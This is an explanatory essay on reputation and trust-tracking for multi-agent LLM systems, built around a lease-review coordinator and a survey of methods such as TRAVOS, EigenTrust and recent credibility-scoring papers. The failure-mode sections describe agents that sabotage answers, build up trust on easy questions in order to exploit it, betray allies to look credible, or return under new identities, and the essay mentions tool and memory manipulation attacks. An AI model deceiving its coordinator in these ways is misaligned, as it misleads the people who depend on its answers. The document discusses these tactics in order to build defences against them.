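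*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) has each agent start from its own experience. The agent calculates the chance that another agent's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of its estimate, and asks other agents for their opinions only if that chance is too low. With a margin of 10 percentage points and a uniform prior, D's 18 right answers out of 20 give a chance of 87%, while two out of two give only 34%.

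The agent also records how well each rater's earlier opinions predicted what the agent later saw for itself. It uses this record to adjust the rater's new opinion towards what it would assume with no information. For example, if a rater whose opinions have a 50% chance of being accurate reports 90 successes and 10 failures, the agent counts this as about four successes and one failure. A rater therefore can't gain influence by inventing a long history.

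Teacy and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 20 raters. When some raters lied, the method was always at least as accurate as the Beta system with its filter. When all 20 lied, both were less accurate than assuming 50% for everyone. Those liars always reported the exact opposite of the truth, so a listener that recognised the pattern could have reversed their reports instead of discarding them.

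EigenTrust, the method of Kamvar and colleagues, was for file-sharing networks, where some users pass on fake files. It weights each rating by the rater's own reputation. Let $c_{ij}$ be the share of its trust that user *i* gives to user *j*, based on good downloads minus bad ones. The system repeats

$$t_j \leftarrow (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

until the trust scores *t* settle. The last term gives a fixed share of trust to a few users whom the designers trust from the start.

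Without that term, a group whose members praised only each other could keep any trust that reached it. With it, if everyone else gives the group a share *x* of their trust, the group ends up with

$$\frac{(1-a)\,x}{a+(1-a)\,x}$$

of the total. If *a* is 0.1, a group that earns no outside trust gets nothing, but one that earns 5% ends up with 31%. A few members could earn that share by providing good files and then vouch for the rest. EigenTrust assumes that users who provide good files also rate others honestly, and this attack exploits that assumption. An agent can likewise be good at reading leases and poor at judging other agents, so its ratings need a record of their own.

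### Scoring language-model agents

The credibility scores of Ebrahimi and colleagues, from May 2025, reward an agent for its part in the team's success. Every agent starts at 0.5. After each question, a judge model marks the team's answer from −1 to 1, and the system estimates each agent's contribution to it. The update is

$$\text{score} \leftarrow \text{score} \times (1 + \eta \times \text{contribution} \times \text{mark}),$$

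where η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1, an agent with a contribution of 0.4 to a fully correct answer rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

Either the judge estimates an agent's contribution, or the system uses the agent's Shapley value, which averages how much the agent improves the result when it joins each possible subset of its teammates. Both methods are unfair to a lone dissenter who is right. If A, B and C outvote D and the team is wrong, the judge may find that D contributed nothing, which leaves D's score unchanged. D's Shapley value would be positive, because adding D makes a right answer more likely. But multiplying that value by the negative mark for the team's wrong answer would lower D's score, unless the system first adjusted the sign.

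In the main tests, three of five agents were told to introduce subtle errors. A coordinator that saw the credibility scores raised a Qwen2.5-7B team's accuracy on school maths from 65% to 75.5%. But a simple majority vote did better than the scores on these problems, partly because some saboteurs gave in to the honest agents and ended up with the right answer. The scores did better than the vote on multiple-choice questions in maths and statistics. They depended heavily on the quality of the judge, GPT-4o mini, and replacing it with a small Llama model cut the Qwen team's accuracy by 54%. The saboteurs also kept the same role throughout, which made them easier to identify than an agent that lies occasionally.

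Epistemic Context Learning, which Zhou and colleagues published in January 2026, instead trains the model that decides which peers to believe. In the first step, the model gets only its peers' past answers and names the most reliable peer. In the second, it answers a new question using its own summary of the peers and their answers to that question. Training rewards both naming the right peer and giving a correct final answer. The table shows how this affected Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, in percent.

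| Training | Maths, peers give answers only | Maths, with reasoning | Code, peers give answers only | Code, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, reward for the answer | 73.0 | 86.5 | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| One step, both rewards | 62.2 | 75.7 | 55.4 | 82.4 |
| Two steps, reward for the answer | 75.7 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 91.9 |
| Two steps, both rewards | 81.1 | 100 | 89.2 | 100 |

Rewarding the model for naming the reliable peer helped only when the model had to name it before seeing the new answers. When the model saw the new answers in the same step, the reward lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that the model had learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the new answers, without using the history.

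This test used the experimenters' own knowledge of which peer was reliable as its standard, and one peer was always right, which no real agent is. A second test used four real models of very different strength as peers. On MMLU-Pro, with peers that gave only answers, the two-step method beat ignoring the history by an average of 7.8 percentage points across eight models when the peers were scripted, and by 3.5 points when they were real. Scripted peers seem to have roughly doubled the benefit, though each test had only 90 questions.

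Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, use trust to decide who reads whom. In each round, an agent receives messages only from the few agents with the highest link scores. The score rises with the sender's trust and confidence, with how much the sender disagrees with the receiver, and with how relevant its role is, and falls with the cost of the message. Trust *T* changes by

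$$T \leftarrow \lambda T + (1-\lambda)\bigl(\rho V + (1-\rho)A\bigr),$$

where *V* is a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning, *A* is its agreement with the majority, λ sets how slowly trust changes and ρ sets the balance between the two. If they count equally, D gains as much trust for being right against the majority as A gains for being wrong with it. The coordinator should leave *A* out.

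With six agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, the method scored 84.3% on school maths, compared with 82.0% when every agent read all the others. It also used less than a third of the tokens. Choosing links by trust alone scored 81.8%, and choosing them at random scored 80.5%. Considering disagreement as well as trust therefore helped, because an agent learns little from a peer with the same answer. The test provides little evidence about long track records, because all six agents ran on the same model and the published algorithm resets trust to equal values for each new question.

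*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent by how it did in similar situations. After each debate, the system stores the question, the state of the discussion, and each agent's response and whether that response was right. In a new debate, it retrieves similar cases and calculates the share in which the agent was right, giving more weight to cases where the agent's response resembled its present one. If three cases have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the agent was right in the first and last, its score is (0.9 + 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. The system labels a response high confidence if the score is above 0.55 and low confidence if it is below 0.45.

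This suits D, whose record on amendments matters more than its record on rent reviews. But the search favours past debates in which the searching agent ended up right. Its peers were probably right more often than usual in those debates, so their scores will tend to be too high. A tracker should retrieve similar cases regardless of outcome.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 60.7% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 57.1% for ordinary debate and 59.3% for a vote among one model's samples. With Qwen3-8B, the gain over debate was only 0.9 points. The method helped more when most agents started out wrong. On economics questions of that kind, agents using Qwen2.5-7B reached the correct answer 29% of the time, compared with 18% in ordinary debate. The agents in each test seem to have been copies of one model, so the reliability scores probably reflect which kinds of answer tend to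 be right more than which agent tends to be right.

None of these four tests therefore shows how well a tracker works over months with different agents that are each correct most of the time, which is what a company most needs to know.

### A design for the lease coordinator

The coordinator's tracker starts with a log. Each answer gets a record like this one for D:

| Field | D's answer |
|---|---|
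| Question and type | Free exit from the warehouse lease; amendments |
| Configuration | Model version, prompt and tools |
| Answer and stated confidence | No; no figure given |
| Messages read before answering | None |
| Evidence | Third amendment, clause 2, which D opened itself |
| Chance of an audit | 50%, because the stakes are high |
| Lawyers' mark | Not yet available |

The evidence field matters most when agents agree. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent store each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence behind it, the reliability of the source and how open the belief is to manipulation. A reviewer can then see what changed a belief. Agreement among other agents strengthens a belief only to the extent that they are independent, have evidence and show no signs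 of coordination. In one of the paper's examples, a seller's agents place bids and post comments to make an item look popular, so a buyer's agent should ask how many separate buyers there are.

In 400 tests of attempts to manipulate an agent's tools or memory, a prototype blocked every attack and still let the agent use every safe tool. Unprotected agents chose the attacker's tool in 6.5% of cases. These results support recording where information came from, but the tests didn't cover the rule for discounting agreement.

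With the log in place, the coordinator handles each question as follows:

1. It collects every agent's answer before any agent sees another's.
2. It looks up each agent's reliability on this type of question, using the agent's past accuracy at its stated confidence.
3. It groups answers that rest on the same document and counts each group once, unless an agent has checked the document against another source.
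4. It limits any agent, and any group of agents on the same model, to multiplying the odds by at most 9.
5. If an agent in the minority cites evidence that someone can check, the coordinator has that evidence checked before deciding.
6. It draws a random sample of answers for the lawyers to mark, and only their marks change an agent's record.

Step 2 has to cope with short records. If an agent got *k* of *n* questions of this type right, the coordinator can estimate its reliability as

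$$\hat p = \frac{s\,m + k}{s + n},$$

where *m* is its estimated reliability on other types and *s* is the number of answers that this wider record may count for. With *s* at 10, the wider record dominates at first, and the specific one takes over after about ten marks.

The cap in step 4 reduces accuracy somewhat. Suppose one agent is right 95% of the time and disagrees with two independent agents that are each right 80% of the time. The exact odds favour the first agent by 19 to 16, but the capped odds favour the other two by 16 to 9. The loss is small here, since the first agent would have been right in only 54% of such disputes. The cap also prevents an agent with an out-of-date record from deciding every dispute by itself.

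Step 5 gives a minority agent a way to win that doesn't depend on its reputation. The check should go to an agent that hasn't seen the votes, with a narrow question such as whether clause 2 removes the right to leave early. To stop agents from demanding too many checks, the coordinator can record how often each agent's evidence held up and prioritize requests from those whose evidence usually holds up.

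### One decision from start to finish

Suppose five of each agent's twenty marked answers were about amendments. D got four of those right, and A, B and C got two each. On the other fifteen questions, D got 14 right and the others 10. With the prior based on the company's experience of similar agents (*a* = 7, *b* = 3), D's estimate for the other questions is 21/25, or 84%, and its estimate for amendments is

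$$\frac{10 \times 0.84 + 4}{10 + 5} = 0.83.$$

The same calculation gives 0.59 for A, B and C. A yes from one of them multiplies the odds of a free exit by 1.42, and a no from D divides those odds by 4.77. C reports 99% confidence every time, so its confidence doesn't affect the result.

The log shows that A, B and C all relied on the same two-page summary and that none of them opened the amendments. D cites clause 2 of the third amendment. The coordinator asks a fresh agent whether that clause removes the right to leave early and whether any later document restores it. Suppose earlier audits have shown that such narrow checks are right 95% of the time, whether the answer is yes or no.

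| Step | Odds after the step |
|---|---|
| Three in four such leases allow a free exit | Yes, 3 to 1 |
| A, B and C say yes, counted once | Yes, 4.3 to 1 |
| D says no | No, 1.1 to 1 |
| The check confirms that the right is gone | No, 21 to 1 |

If the coordinator had counted A, B and C separately, the odds before the check would have been 1.8 to 1 in favour of yes. The coordinator used the records and the log to correct those odds, but the question remained almost open until the check settled it.

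The coordinator can work out in advance whether the check is worth running. Suppose again that wrongly promising a free exit is five times as bad as wrongly ruling one out, which counts as a loss of 1. Without the check, the coordinator would answer no and have a 47% chance of ruling out an exit that exists, for an expected loss of 0.47. With the check, it would answer according to the result, and its expected loss would be 0.16. The check reduces the expected loss by 0.31, so it is worth running if it uses resources worth less than that.

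A month later, the lawyers confirm that D was right. The estimate of D's reliability on amendments rises from 83% to 84%, and the estimates for A, B and C fall from 59% to 55%. One lease should not change a record by much. The coordinator waits for the lawyers' answer before updating any record, because if it relied on its own check and the check was wrong, it would penalise the agents that were right.

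A company can phase the tracker in. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to harm. The tracker could first run alongside the existing method without affecting decisions, so that the lawyers can compare the two on the same leases. It could then decide only low-stakes questions.

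### How a tracker can fail

An agent can earn trust on easy questions and then exploit it on a hard one. Suppose it answers 100 simple questions correctly, which brings its estimated reliability to 107/110. If it has no marks on amendments, the coordinator falls back on that overall figure, and the agent's first answer about an amendment would multiply the odds by 36. The cap reduces this to 9, which is still too much. For high-stakes questions, the coordinator should ignore the agent's wider record and start from how agents in general do on that type of question, which gives a multiplier of 2.3. This also holds back honest experts, who need 20 correct answers in a row about amendments to reach the cap.

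Helpful behaviour can also be part of a deception. Li and colleagues describe how a player who is secretly a wolf in the party game Werewolf can denounce another wolf to win the villagers' trust. The accusation is true, so checking it won't expose the accuser. The villagers should accept the fact without concluding that the accuser is on their side. The coordinator should do the same with an agent from a company that stands to gain from the decision, and require checkable evidence whenever a high-stakes decision depends on that agent's word.

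An agent with a bad record may return under a new name. If newcomers start at 70%, agent A, whose overall estimate is 63%, would gain by registering again. Starting unknown agents at 50%, which gives their answers no weight, removes that incentive but ignores what honest newcomers know. Kamvar and colleagues suggest a cost of entry to stop one attacker from creating thousands of identities, though a fee also deters small honest providers.

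How serious this problem is depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Within one company, the coordinator can refuse agents that the company hasn't registered. Between companies, it needs a reliable way to tell who operates an agent, and Reid and colleagues list identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Until those standards exist, the coordinator can apply the cap to each company, so that ten agents from one company together have no more influence than one agent.

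The easiest way to avoid false ratings is to ignore ratings and count only the lawyers' marks. Agents then can't praise their allies or run down their rivals, but the coordinator learns nothing from other companies' experience. If it needs that experience, it can discount each rater's opinions according to its past accuracy, as in TRAVOS, though this takes time to work. In one of Teacy and colleagues' tests, half the raters lied and the agent had only ten earlier dealings with each rater. Adding their opinions to its own experience temporarily made its estimates worse.

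A model update can suddenly make an agent's record out of date. TRAVOS assumes that behaviour never changes, and the memory in Jin and colleagues' tests stayed fixed once testing began. When D's configuration changes, the coordinator could give D's old record a quarter of its original weight. D's 18 right and 2 wrong answers would then count as 4.5 and 0.5, which lowers its overall estimate from 83% to 77% until new marks arrive. If the update changed nothing important, the coordinator underrates a good agent for a while. Retesting D shortens that period, but it takes computing time, and the lawyers have to keep the test questions fresh.

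Good agents may also never get a chance to earn trust. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest users and had everyone download from the most trusted user available. One user ended up handling nearly every request it could answer. This user varied from run to run, so the outcome depended a lot on luck. They then had users choose in proportion to trust, with a 10% chance of picking someone with no trust. The busiest user's share fell to 8%, and the number of fake files downloaded did not increase.

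If the coordinator has a 10% chance of consulting a newcomer on each question, and the lawyers audit 10% of answers, the newcomer gets one mark per hundred questions and needs 2,000 questions to collect the twenty marks that D has. Giving the newcomer old questions that the lawyers have already marked is much faster. The coordinator can also ask it current questions and log its answers without using them, which takes computing time but puts no decision at risk.

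### Checking the claim or asking one strong agent

A reliability tracker would be unnecessary if the coordinator could check claims directly or rely on one excellent agent. Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose credibility scores need a capable judge, concede that giving the task to a stronger judge might work better than using a team. Their programming test supports this doubt about teams. A single Llama 3.2 agent solved 32% of 50 problems before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved 12% or 16%, depending on how the agents communicated.

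The results of Epistemic Context Learning with real peers also support this view. Gemini 3 Flash, the strong peer, scored 85.6% on MMLU-Pro by itself. Eight models could consult it and three weak peers, and had to name the most reliable peer first. When the peers gave only answers, these models scored between 71.1% and 86.7%. Asking Gemini 3 Flash directly would have done about as well as the best of them, without needing any history. In the test on Colombian law, the best model alone also beat the vote of all 15.

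But somebody has to find out which agent is strongest, and for which questions. A benchmark result is also a track record, and it goes out of date in the same way. A single agent also gives no warning when it is wrong, whereas the coordinator knew to look more closely at this lease because D disagreed with A, B and C. And a stronger model can't replace an agent that has information nobody else can see. If only the landlord's agent can see a letter about the lease, the coordinator has to decide how far to believe that agent's account.

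Each check costs money, and when the checker is another model, its reliability needs a record too. Suppose a perfect check costs a tenth as much as the error it would prevent. Then an answer is worth checking if it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The coordinator should check an answer from an agent that is right 83% of the time and accept one from an agent that is right 95% of the time, but it needs records to tell the two agents apart.

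Tracking is therefore hardest to justify where answers are easy to check, or where one agent is clearly better than the rest and can see the same evidence. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that an extra layer of stored beliefs can be brittle and accumulate errors. A company with a handful of agents and few marked answers should start with the log, separate answers and random audits, and give its agents equal weight. It can add individual weights when the marks show that the agents really differ in reliability.

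For the lease, tracking and checking work better together than alone. Checking the whole file would mean reading several hundred pages, and the agents' records left the odds close to even. D's citation narrowed the check to one clause and a search for later amendments.
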